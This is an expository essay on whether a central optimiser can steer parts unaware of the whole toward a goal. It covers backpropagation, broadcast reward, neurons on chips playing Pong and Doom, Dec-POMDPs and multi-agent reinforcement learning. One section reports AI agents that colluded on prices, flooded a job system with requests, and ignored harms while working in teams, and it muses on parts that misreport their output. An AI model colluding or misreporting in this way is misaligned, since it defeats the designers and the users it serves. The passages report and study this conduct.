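# Whether a central optimiser can steer agents that are unaware of the whole toward goals none of them holds

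## What the question asks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, some of which make it more likely to fire and others less likely. It sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to only when these inputs add up to more than a threshold. Nothing else determines whether it fires. A person can search for a lost key even though none of the inputs to any single neuron carries information about the search.

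The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that no cell in a person "knows who you are, or cares" (quoted in Brain Pickings, *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on Memes, Luck, Consciousness, and the Meaning of Life*, 2012). Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, locate a brain's intelligence in how its neurons are connected, and treat learning as a change in those connections. On this view, learning can change what the brain does without any neuron knowing more than it did before.

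The question is whether a central optimiser can get a system of many parts to pursue an overall objective when no part has that objective as its own goal, or even any information about it. The parts may be artificial neurons, robots, people or AI agents. The system, considered as one thing that acts, is called the whole. A central optimiser is a person, program or process that scores the whole and changes the parts, their links or their surroundings to raise that score, which is the overall objective.

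The brain is good evidence that parts unaware of the whole can make up a whole with goals, but poor evidence about central steering, because nothing in the brain appears to do the steering. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that "there is no traffic cop in your head", meaning no controller at the top hands out the tasks. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) says the brain has no single cost function (a number that measures how badly the whole is doing) and no master controller that could send billions of neurons their corrections. In a text on Edge, Dennett describes most cells of the body as something like willing slaves doing stereotyped jobs, and says he was mistaken to have thought the same of neurons. If he is right, neurons may have some agenda of their own, even though they are the standard example of obedient parts.

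### What the parts do not know

Someone who calls the parts "unaware" may be making any of three claims:

- No part knows the state of the whole.
- No part holds the overall objective. To hold a goal is to choose actions because they bring the goal about.
- No part represents the overall objective. To represent a goal is to carry internal information that stands for it, whether or not one acts on it.

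An agent can be unaware of the whole and still hold its goal. A soldier in fog may badly want the army to win and have no idea how the battle is going. Holding a goal does seem to require representing it in some way, so parts that do not represent the objective presumably do not hold it. But representing a goal is not enough to hold it. A supermarket cashier may know the store's profit target to the penny and still come to work for the wages.

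*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), which sets out a mathematical model of coordination, distinguishes these kinds of ignorance. The agents in the model need not know the global signal, observe one another's states or represent any global objective. Each updates itself in response to its own state and a local pressure from the surrounding system. Such agents are unaware in the strict sense, because they know neither the state of the whole nor the overall objective.

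Biologists describe living tissue in similar terms. Cells at the tip of a tail can remodel into fingers even without local damage. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to anatomical goals stored at the level of the whole body, "of which the individual cells know nothing".

A large team with a leader does not automatically meet this standard. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 AI agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and split the work among the other 999. But the prompt listed all 60 statements the team had to prove, including the final theorem, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Every agent could therefore represent the overall objective and look up much of the project's state. The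 team divided labour among informed workers, which is a different and older achievement.

### When a whole has a goal

If no part contains the goal, an observer can look for one in how the whole behaves. As a working test, the whole pursues a goal if it reaches the same result from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance.

A crew building a house passes this test. If someone sneaks in at night, knocks down a wall and moves the timber, the crew will finish later but still build the house on the blueprint. Billiard balls fail because a small nudge to one of them early on changes where they all come to rest.

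A short calculation shows the test at work with no minds involved. To find the square root of two, a program can minimise (x² − 2)² by starting from a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with

x − 0.01 · 4x(x² − 2),

where 4x(x² − 2) is the slope of the function at x. From a guess of 1 the value climbs to about 1.414 and stays there. If someone overwrites it with 3 halfway through, it comes back down to 1.414. If someone overwrites it with −1, it settles at −1.414 instead. So the program recovers from some disturbances and not from others, and any claim that a system "returns to its goal" needs to come with the range over which it does so.

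The test is lenient enough that a ball in a bowl passes it, because the ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side. It seems best to treat passing as a matter of degree, based on how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome. A barrier halfway down the bowl would stop the ball, whereas a robot with orders to bring the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The observer also has to name the result in advance. Otherwise almost any system would pass, since every system ends up somewhere and the observer could call that place its goal.

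Philosophers have long argued about when several individuals form one agent, but their accounts generally lack the formal tools to identify such agents rigorously, according to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). The behavioural test is less exact, but it allows a group to have a goal that none of its members has, such as a termite colony's goal of building a mound.

### When the optimiser acts

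Some central optimisers act only while designing or training the system. An engineer who trains a neural network, freezes it and ships it is a design-time optimiser. Artificial neural networks usually learn this way. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* points out that the standard algorithm corrects an artificial network's connections during a separate training phase, whereas a brain learns while in use.

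A motorway control room is a run-time optimiser. Its operators change the speed limits on overhead signs as queues form, and drivers don't need to know why the limit has dropped to 80.

A design-time optimiser observes the whole only in rehearsal, so it can't correct the parts if conditions later change. A run-time optimiser must keep observing the whole and reaching the parts, and its steering ends if the control room or its cables fail. Under the working test, any recovery from a disturbance after the design-time optimiser has gone must come from the parts themselves. If a control room produces the recovery, it is fair to ask whether the goal belongs to the traffic or to the control room.

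Order can also arise without an optimiser. A flock of birds turns and regroups as if it were one animal, though nobody scores the flock and adjusts the birds. In 1986 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds reproduced the effect with three local rules: each simulated bird avoids crowding its neighbours, steers towards their average heading, and steers towards their average position. Natural flocking is self-organisation, but the simulated flock is a less pure case because Reynolds was looking for rules that would make it resemble a real one, which makes him a kind of optimiser at the design stage.

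### What an optimiser can change

A central optimiser that leaves the parts unaware still has a good deal to work with. It can change:

- the parts' rules, meaning how each part turns its inputs into actions, as training does to an artificial neuron;
- their rewards, as when a city charges drivers for entering the centre at rush hour;
- their information, as when a navigation app shows some routes and leaves out others;
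- the membership of the group, as when a coach drops one player and brings on another;
- the division of work, as when a manager decides which programmer writes which piece of a program.

The options are similar for teams of language models. For *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a software framework in which the experimenter sets five things for each agent: the underlying model, a role (standing instructions that describe its responsibilities), its tools, which other agents it can interact with, and its initial tasks. The model and role fix the agent's rules, its tools and links to other agents largely determine what it can find out, and the initial tasks begin the division of work. Rewards are not on the list, presumably because the developer has already finished using them to train the model.

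Their basic team also combines the two kinds of timing. Before the run begins, the experimenters fix one project manager, eight coders and the links between them. During the run, the manager explores the existing code, splits the job into eight modules and gives one to each coder. The coders cannot communicate directly with one another.

### Agents, rewards and blame

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that reads yesterday's sales and sets today's umbrella price. A reward is a number the agent tries to increase, in this case the day's profit. A private reward is one that belongs to a single part of the system rather than to the whole.

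Private rewards can pull a group well away from what its designer wants, and choosing them well is itself a design problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. A market designer relying on competition to keep prices low would have got a cartel. With a private channel between them, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

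Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error. Without being told the right price, the umbrella program tries several prices, records what each one earned and gradually shifts towards those that earned more.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0, even though both would prefer the 3 points from cooperating. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated version in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily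 good for the whole. The natural approach for a central optimiser that cannot give agents orders is to change the game so that it has an equilibrium that is better for the whole.

Credit assignment means working out how much each part contributed to the result of the whole. When a football team loses by one goal, for example, the coach has to decide whether to blame the goalkeeper, the midfielder who lost the ball, or a substitution made twenty minutes earlier. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* uses the term for giving neurons credit or blame for their contribution to the final behaviour. This is difficult in a network with many layers, because an early neuron's effect on the output depends on the layers in between.

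A coach can tell all eleven players that they lost, or tell each one what to do differently. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* makes the same distinction between broadcasting one teaching signal to every neuron and sending different signals to different neurons. Artificial networks have a working method for sending individual signals. How the brain works out each neuron's contribution to an outcome remains unknown, so the comparison with neurons doesn't give a designer a method to copy where one would be most useful.

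### Why it matters for AI

AI developers mostly test their models one at a time, but users increasingly run them in groups. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems were "developed and tested in isolation" even though they would soon interact. Developers were still reporting little multi-agent testing in August 2026. For *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation, a simulated business contest named Vending Bench Arena.

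Anderson argues that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their members, so testing single models may not be enough. Some experiments now support this. On most of the tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues tried, a team did worse on safety goals than a single agent running on the same model. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own subtask even when they saw a harm that they would have acted on alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

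Nobody in these experiments tried to steer a group towards a bad result, and no agent needed to want one. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

Deliberate steering raises a further problem. Much of the safety training of language models teaches them to refuse harmful requests, but a model can do this only if it can recognise the harm. An agent that knows only its own piece of the work may have no way to recognise it.

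## Correcting each unit from the error of the whole

Backpropagation, the standard way to train an artificial neural network, is a clear case of a central optimiser steering parts that are unaware of the whole. An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. After each training example, a program measures how far the network's answer was from the right one. It then works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

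### A training step with numbers

A small network learning "exclusive or" can show the whole procedure. It gets two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit can't do this, because any weights that make it respond to each input alone make it respond even more strongly to both together. The network therefore needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output.

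Suppose the network has two hidden units, A and B, each with a weight of 1 on both inputs. A outputs its weighted sum. B first subtracts 1 from its sum, and neither can output less than 0. The output unit multiplies A's output by 1 and B's by −1, then adds the results. This network gets three of the four cases right, but for the inputs (1, 1), A outputs 2 and B outputs 1, so the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0.

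The program measures the error as E = ½(y − t)², where y is the network's answer and t is the right one. Here E is 0.5. The derivative of E with respect to y is y − t = 1, so raising the answer slightly would raise the error by about the same amount.

B affects the answer only through a weight of −1, so the derivative for B's output is 1 × (−1) = −1. The minus sign means a larger output from B would reduce the error. The same calculation for A gives 1 × 1 = 1. To get the derivative for a weight, the program multiplies the derivative of the unit the weight feeds by the input the weight carries. It then subtracts a tenth of the result from the weight.

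| Weight | Before | Derivative | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight on each input | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B's weight on each input | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Output unit's weight on A | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Output unit's weight on B | −1 | 1 | −1.1 |

With the new weights, the answer to (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.12. The step also does some damage, since the answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were right, fall from 1 to 0.61. Over all four cases the sum of squared errors still falls from 1 to about 0.32, and further steps on all four bring it towards zero. (Ordinary training would also adjust the 1 that B subtracts. Leaving it fixed keeps the arithmetic short.)

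Deeper networks need one more rule. If a unit feeds several units in the next layer, the program multiplies each of their derivatives by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own response. In symbols, for unit j feeding units k,

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ,

where δ is a unit's derivative, a its weighted sum, f′ the slope of its response at that sum, and w a connecting weight. In the example both slopes were 1. Repeating the rule layer by layer gives every unit its own correction, however far it is from the output.

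In this step B was unaware in the strict sense. It received only its two inputs, 1 and 1, and the number −1, without the right answer, the score of 0.5 or A's output. Nothing in its inputs identified the task as "exclusive or". B could not have recovered the size of the network's mistake from the −1, because a mistake of ½ passing through a weight of −2 would have produced the same number. If a network learning to recognise faces had sent B the same inputs and derivative, B's weights would have changed in exactly the same way.

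The program, by contrast, holds the right answers, reads every unit's output and can overwrite any weight. The goal also seems to be in the program, at least by the working test of returning to a result after a disturbance. If someone reset the output unit's weight on B to zero halfway through training, later steps would rebuild it. Once the developer freezes the weights and ships the network, the same damage would be permanent.

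### One reward for every unit

A central optimiser that can score a system but can't calculate derivatives, for instance because it can't see the weights, can still send every unit the same score as a reward. Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE rule shows how units can learn from this. Each unit varies its behaviour at random, then makes a variation more likely if it coincided with a better reward than usual, and less likely if the reward was worse. In 2003 Sebastian Seung applied the idea to the synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to the next. Real synapses often fail to release their chemical messenger. Seung's "hedonistic synapse" becomes more likely to release if a reward follows a release, and more likely to fail if a reward follows a failure.

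The network above, before its training step, illustrates this. Suppose A and B each add 0.1 to their output or subtract 0.1 from it, at random, on the inputs (1, 1). If both go up or both go down, their effects cancel and the error stays at 0.5. If A goes up and B goes down, the answer becomes 1.2 and the error 0.72. If A goes down and B goes up, the answer becomes 0.8 and the error 0.32. Each unit divides the change in the error by the change in its own output. Over the four combinations A gets 0, 0, 2.2 and 1.8, which average 1, and B gets 0, 0, −2.2 and −1.8, which average −1. These are the derivatives that backpropagation calculated, but no single trial produced either of them, and half of the trials gave the units no information because the error didn't change.

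The problem gets worse as the network grows. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the derivatives of N units that all make small random nudges of the same size. When the first unit divides the change in the error by its own nudge, it gets approximately

g₁ ± g₂ ± g₃ … ± g_N,

where each sign is as likely to be plus as minus. Only g₁ is of any use to it. The other N − 1 terms come from what the other units happened to do on that trial. They average zero in the long run, but if all the derivatives have the same size g, their sum on a single trial is typically about g√(N − 1). With 101 units the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and with a million units it is about a thousand times as large.

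Averaging over T trials divides the noise by √T, so a unit needs roughly N trials before the noise is no larger than the signal. A network of a million units therefore needs about a million trials to get a rough estimate of what backpropagation calculates exactly from one forward and one backward pass. This trial count is somewhat too high for networks in which only a few units affect the result, because the others add little noise.

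Broadcast reward can still be enough for a small task. Chadderdon, Neymotin and colleagues (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning of Targeted Movement in a Spiking Neuronal Model*, used it to train a simulated motor cortex to turn a single-jointed forearm towards a target. The whole network got a reward when the hand moved closer and a punishment when it moved away, and random "babbling" movements supplied the variation. This is an easy test because the forearm can only turn one way or the other.

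Broadcast reward is the weaker signal, yet it leaves the units slightly better informed about the objective, because every unit receives the score on every trial, while under backpropagation B never receives it. The number carries no information about what the score measures, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the units represent the goal. But a designer who wanted to give the units as little information as possible about the overall objective would do better to send each one its own derivative.

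### Do real neurons get individual corrections?

The brain has broadcast signals. Chemicals such as dopamine reach large groups of neurons, whether or not each neuron helped. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, says that learning from these signals works but is inefficient, since every neuron and synapse gets essentially the same one.

Researchers have long doubted whether the brain also has something like backpropagation. To work out B's correction, the program used the strength of the connection from B to the output unit. In a brain, the correction would have to come back through other synapses, and it is hard to see how those could have the same strengths as the forward ones. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened this objection in 2016 by showing that a network can learn even if its return connections have fixed random strengths, because the forward strengths gradually come into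 rough agreement with them. Timing is still a problem, because a brain learns while in use and so can't keep corrections apart from ordinary input by handling them at different times.

One proposed answer separates the two kinds of signal in space instead of time. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have basal dendrites (input branches) near the cell body and a long apical dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface. Ordinary input arrives mostly near the cell body, and feedback from other areas mostly at the far end of the apical dendrite. In the model of *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), neighbouring cells send the apical dendrite a prediction of its upcoming feedback. If the prediction is right, the two cancel. Whatever remains is an error signal, and the neuron's synapses adjust continuously to reduce it,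 without a separate training phase. The paper includes a mathematical argument that the result approximates backpropagation.

Other theorists put the errors elsewhere. In *Dendritic predictive coding* (2022), the neuron computes them on its basal dendrites, and the apical dendrite carries predictions. The paper argues, in part, that inhibition of the apical dendrite is too slow to calculate errors while the senses are supplying new input, though it allows that the cortex may use both mechanisms. The models also differ on how an error gets from one brain area to the next. According to *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), each area reconstructs the error locally from a mixed signal in some models, and a separate population of neurons carries it in others.

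This is difficult to test because nobody knows what a given neuron contributes to a task such as playing the piano. Harnett's team avoided the problem by deciding the contributions themselves. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, they connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. The difference in activity between the groups rotated the pattern, and the mouse got a sugary reward when it reached a target angle, which more activity in the first group helped and more in the second hindered. All six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

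In every mouse, dendritic signals in the first group were relatively strong compared with those in the cell body while the error was shrinking, and relatively weak while it was growing. The second group showed the reverse pattern. A broadcast error signal should instead affect the dendrites of both groups in the same way. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and learning suffered.

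This is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive signals matched to their own role, but it falls short of showing that the cortex does backpropagation. The signals reflected whether the error was rising or falling, whereas classical backpropagation sends the error itself. They were also faint. A classifier using the dendritic signals could tell trials that were about to succeed from those about to fail 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The inhibitory cells reduced the neurons' activity in general, which might by itself impair learning. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* leaves open where the signals come from and whether they change synapses or are instead part of the brain's moment-to-moment processing.

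The experimenters did impose an arbitrary objective on a few neurons. But they worked through a mouse that presumably wanted the sugar, so the whole animal already had a goal they could use.

### Pong in a dish

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected neurons grown on a chip, outside any animal, to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. The neurons were either cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, about 800,000 to a chip, or human neurons grown from stem cells. Electrodes under the cells could both stimulate them and record their activity.

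Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where they stimulated the cells and at what rate. The software compared activity in regions of the chip that the researchers had chosen in advance, and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

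The choice of feedback came from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living systems act to make their sensory input less surprising. If the theory applies to neurons in a dish, they should come to avoid activity that leads to unpredictable input, and playing better is one way to do that.

The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen:

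| Group | Sessions | Separate units tested | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Neurons moving the paddle without information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| Chips with nutrient fluid and no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No |
| Simulated paddle driven by random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

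In the later period both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group, and they missed fewer serves than they had at the start. However, the human cultures began worse than most of the controls, and their later advantage in rallies of more than three hits was significant only against the simulated paddle. The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are weaker evidence than the same number of sessions with different cultures.

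A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation, some got silence after a miss, and for others the ball bounced and play went on. Only the first group improved over the session. The silent group still did better than the group without feedback, which partly fits the theory, because the ball's restart was unpredictable. But the free energy principle isn't the only possible explanation. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that regular bursts might stabilise recently active connections, and irregular ones disrupt them.

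This method of steering is much closer to broadcast reward than to backpropagation. The researchers decided what counted as success, but they could not calculate what an individual cell should change, and their equipment was too coarse to target one. The cells' own plasticity had to do the credit assignment. Learning did not reliably carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures appeared to start again in each session, so the evidence that the dish as a whole had acquired a goal is weak.

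The paper's wording caused more dispute than its data. Kagan and colleagues concluded that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected specifically to this claim in a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), and called the negative reaction among scientists legitimate. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the work "super cool" but described the results as simple circuit responses.

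In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) said they had meant "sentient" in a technical and deliberately modest sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. In that sense the claim is fairly weak, and a reader who takes the word to mean capable of feeling will misunderstand it. They also acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work the critics identified. There was a good deal of earlier work. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes cultures that, well before DishBrain, controlled a simulated animal, and others that learned to keep a simulated aircraft steady.

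### Cultured neurons by 2026

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells the CL1, a self-contained unit that keeps neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. In February 2026 it released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. They played badly, and their character often died. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the neurons combined with a standard learning algorithm did better than the algorithm alone.

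It is not clear how much of the playing the neurons did, because the program that turned their activity into moves could itself learn. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, warned in its documentation that this program tends to start choosing the moves. Cole included settings that let others replace parts of the system with zeros or random numbers to test whether the cells matter. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the demonstration is poor evidence that anyone has steered the neurons towards playing Doom.

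A simpler task has produced better evidence. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had cultures of neurons search for food on a simulated six-by-six grid. The stimulation indicated only whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). Activity in three regions of the chip made the searcher go forward, turn left or turn right. The culture received regular bursts of stimulation after a success and random stimulation after anything else. The software that delivered the stimulation and translated activity into movement stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to happen in the culture.

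Their setup also had a central optimiser, a server that tried all 1,296 combinations of six settings, such as the frequency, strength and duration of the pulses. It tested them on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours and scored the results, but never altered a neuron directly. Only 12 combinations led to consistent learning. With these, the cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as a baseline of replayed spontaneous activity. They also beat a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning program, by 18% to 25%. However, both had only 150 moves to learn from, which is very little for a deep Q-network.

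Zhou and colleagues found no learning in chips without neurons or in tests where they scrambled the link between regions and actions. With the worst settings, the cultures adapted, but their actions matched the smell less and less over time. Since the researchers chose the 12 combinations for their high scores, some of the advantage could be luck, though they report that learning reappeared when they applied the settings to other cultures. The task is tiny, and they acknowledge that stimulation in one trial may have affected the next.

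Another group, at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, used the CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü*. The group used reservoir computing, in which the neurons transform incoming signals into complicated patterns and only the software that reads those patterns is trained. This cuts the training time from days to minutes. Since the neurons needn't change, the method uses them without steering them.

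The hardware is growing faster than the evidence about what it can do. *The Biological Data Center* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a rack of 20 CL1 units went live in Singapore in August 2026, that a site in Melbourne runs 120, and that each unit holds about 200,000 neurons. That implies 4 million neurons for the Singapore rack, but *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) gives 16 million. The higher figure may refer to capacity, since Scientific American reports that a unit can house about 800,000. In November, *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) described HIVE, a system in which 15 units work on different parts of a problem. Each culture, itself a whole made of neurons, would then be part of a larger whole. Early experiments reportedly suggest that HIVE could outperform conventional AI on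 certain tasks, but showing that connecting the cultures adds anything would require published comparisons with a single culture.

### Parts without interests

Backpropagation's success may not carry over to agents that have their own goals. A program changed hidden unit B by overwriting its weights. The unit had no goals of its own, such as keeping its old weights or increasing its output, so the program only had to work out which change would reduce the whole network's error.

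If B were instead a contractor paid for every unit of output, and the correction were to produce less, the derivative would still be correct, but the contractor would have a reason to ignore it. The contractor might also misreport the output, and the program would then calculate the wrong corrections for everyone else too. Backpropagation has no step for either problem, because it relies on the optimiser being able to read every part accurately and change it at will.

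Cultured neurons are harder to classify. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, told Scientific American that asking whether they like playing is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function. Yet the DishBrain team couldn't rewrite the cells, and relied on what it believed was their existing tendency to avoid unpredictable input. That is somewhat closer to offering an incentive than to setting a weight. The experiment never rewarded the cells for missing the ball, so it didn't test what happens when a part gains by letting the whole fail. An engineer can give each learning agent a reward tailored to its contribution, but the agent will pursue that reward by any means it finds, including ones the engineer didn't intend.

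## Finding local rules that produce a global result

A designer can avoid the problem of self-interested parts by using parts that simply follow rules. The designer then has to find rules that produce the right result when each part has only local information, meaning what it can observe itself.

Anyone can find out what a set of local rules produces by running the system. The best-known example of such a system is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The inverse problem is to find rules that produce a desired pattern. Trying every possible rule is hopeless even on this grid. A cell and its neighbours can be in 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, and a rule has to specify whether the cell lives or dies after each one, so there are 2⁵¹² possible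 rules, a number with 155 digits.

### Why the general problem is so hard

Researchers usually state the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions and observations available to each agent, the probabilities that link them, and one reward for the whole team. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. Their combined actions determine the reward and the probability of each next state.

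An agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had so far. A central optimiser solves the problem by finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward. The agents do not need to see the reward.

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes a standard test problem in which two agents face two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. Each agent can listen for the tiger but hears it behind the wrong door 15% of the time. Neither knows what the other has heard.

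The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations. A policy specifies an action for the first step, one for each of the two observations that could follow, one for each of the four possible sequences of two observations, and so on. Over T steps that makes 2^T − 1 situations with two choices in each, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) policies.

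| Steps | Situations | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The problem is also hard because each agent sees only its own observations. The best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has observed, so the optimiser has to choose whole policies together. A single controller that saw both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more policies, about 4.4 trillion for three steps, but it could work out the best action after each sequence of observations separately.

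*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves how much harder this is. The proof dates from around 2000 and covers tasks with fewer steps than the world has states. If one agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, which roughly means the work grows at a manageable rate. If one agent sees only part of the state, the exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents who each see only part of it, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist, and in the worst case a solver most likely needs doubly exponential time, like the growth in the table.

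The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a short game. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles, given restrictions on which tiles may lie next to each other. In the game, each of two agents learns the coordinates of one random square, bit by bit, and then names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if they are the same square and the tiles differ. Since neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies amount to a complete and correct tiling. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million squares, but the coordinates take only 40 steps to reveal. The optimiser has to solve the entire puzzle beforehand so that the agents only have to look up a tile.

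This is a worst case, and real problems are often easier. In "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) gave up the guarantee of finding the best policies. They let each agent use only its most recent observations and discarded unpromising candidates during the search. On a box-pushing task of up to 100 steps, they found policies within 1% of an upper limit on what any policies could achieve. Their method handles tasks more than ten times as long as those exact solvers can handle.

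It also helps if the agents are interchangeable, because the optimiser then needs to know only how many agents follow each policy, as Karabulut and Braun (2026) point out in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*. If 12 agents each choose among the 8 two-step policies in the table, there are about 69 billion ways to assign policies to individuals but only 50,388 possible combinations of head counts. This slows the growth that comes from adding agents, but the number of policies still explodes as the task gets longer.

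### Central training, local action

Most designers give up on exact solutions and let the agents learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls centralised training with decentralised execution the dominant approach for cooperative agents. During training, often in a simulator, the optimiser can use the true state of the world and everything the agents observe and do. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and whatever messages the design allows. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s.

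Value decomposition networks (VDN) are a simple example. Each agent has a neural network that uses the agent's own past observations to give a value to every action the agent could take. During training, the program adds up the values of the actions the agents chose and compares the sum with an estimate of the team's total reward from then on. It then adjusts all the networks together through backpropagation to reduce the difference. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Because the total is a sum, these separate choices also give the highest total.

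VDN adds up a separate value for each agent's action, so it can fail if the right action depends on what another agent is doing at the same moment. Suppose two robots can each lift a table, sweep or wait. The team gets 10 points if both lift, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise. While both robots choose at random, lifting earns an average of (10 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −4.7, while sweeping or waiting earns (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The sum can't represent the fact that lifting is good only if the other robot lifts too, so both robots are likely to learn to leave the table alone.

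QMIX, a popular successor to VDN, combines the agents' values more flexibly than a sum. It still requires that the total never decreases when one agent's value increases, and according to Amato it should also fail on problems of this kind. Newer methods such as QPLEX loosen the restriction further.

Other designs train the agents with a central critic, a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), a critic with information from every group of robots guides the training. The designers then discard the critic, and each group works without access to the global state. Messages between groups sometimes get lost, so each group has a predictor that learns from the true messages during training.

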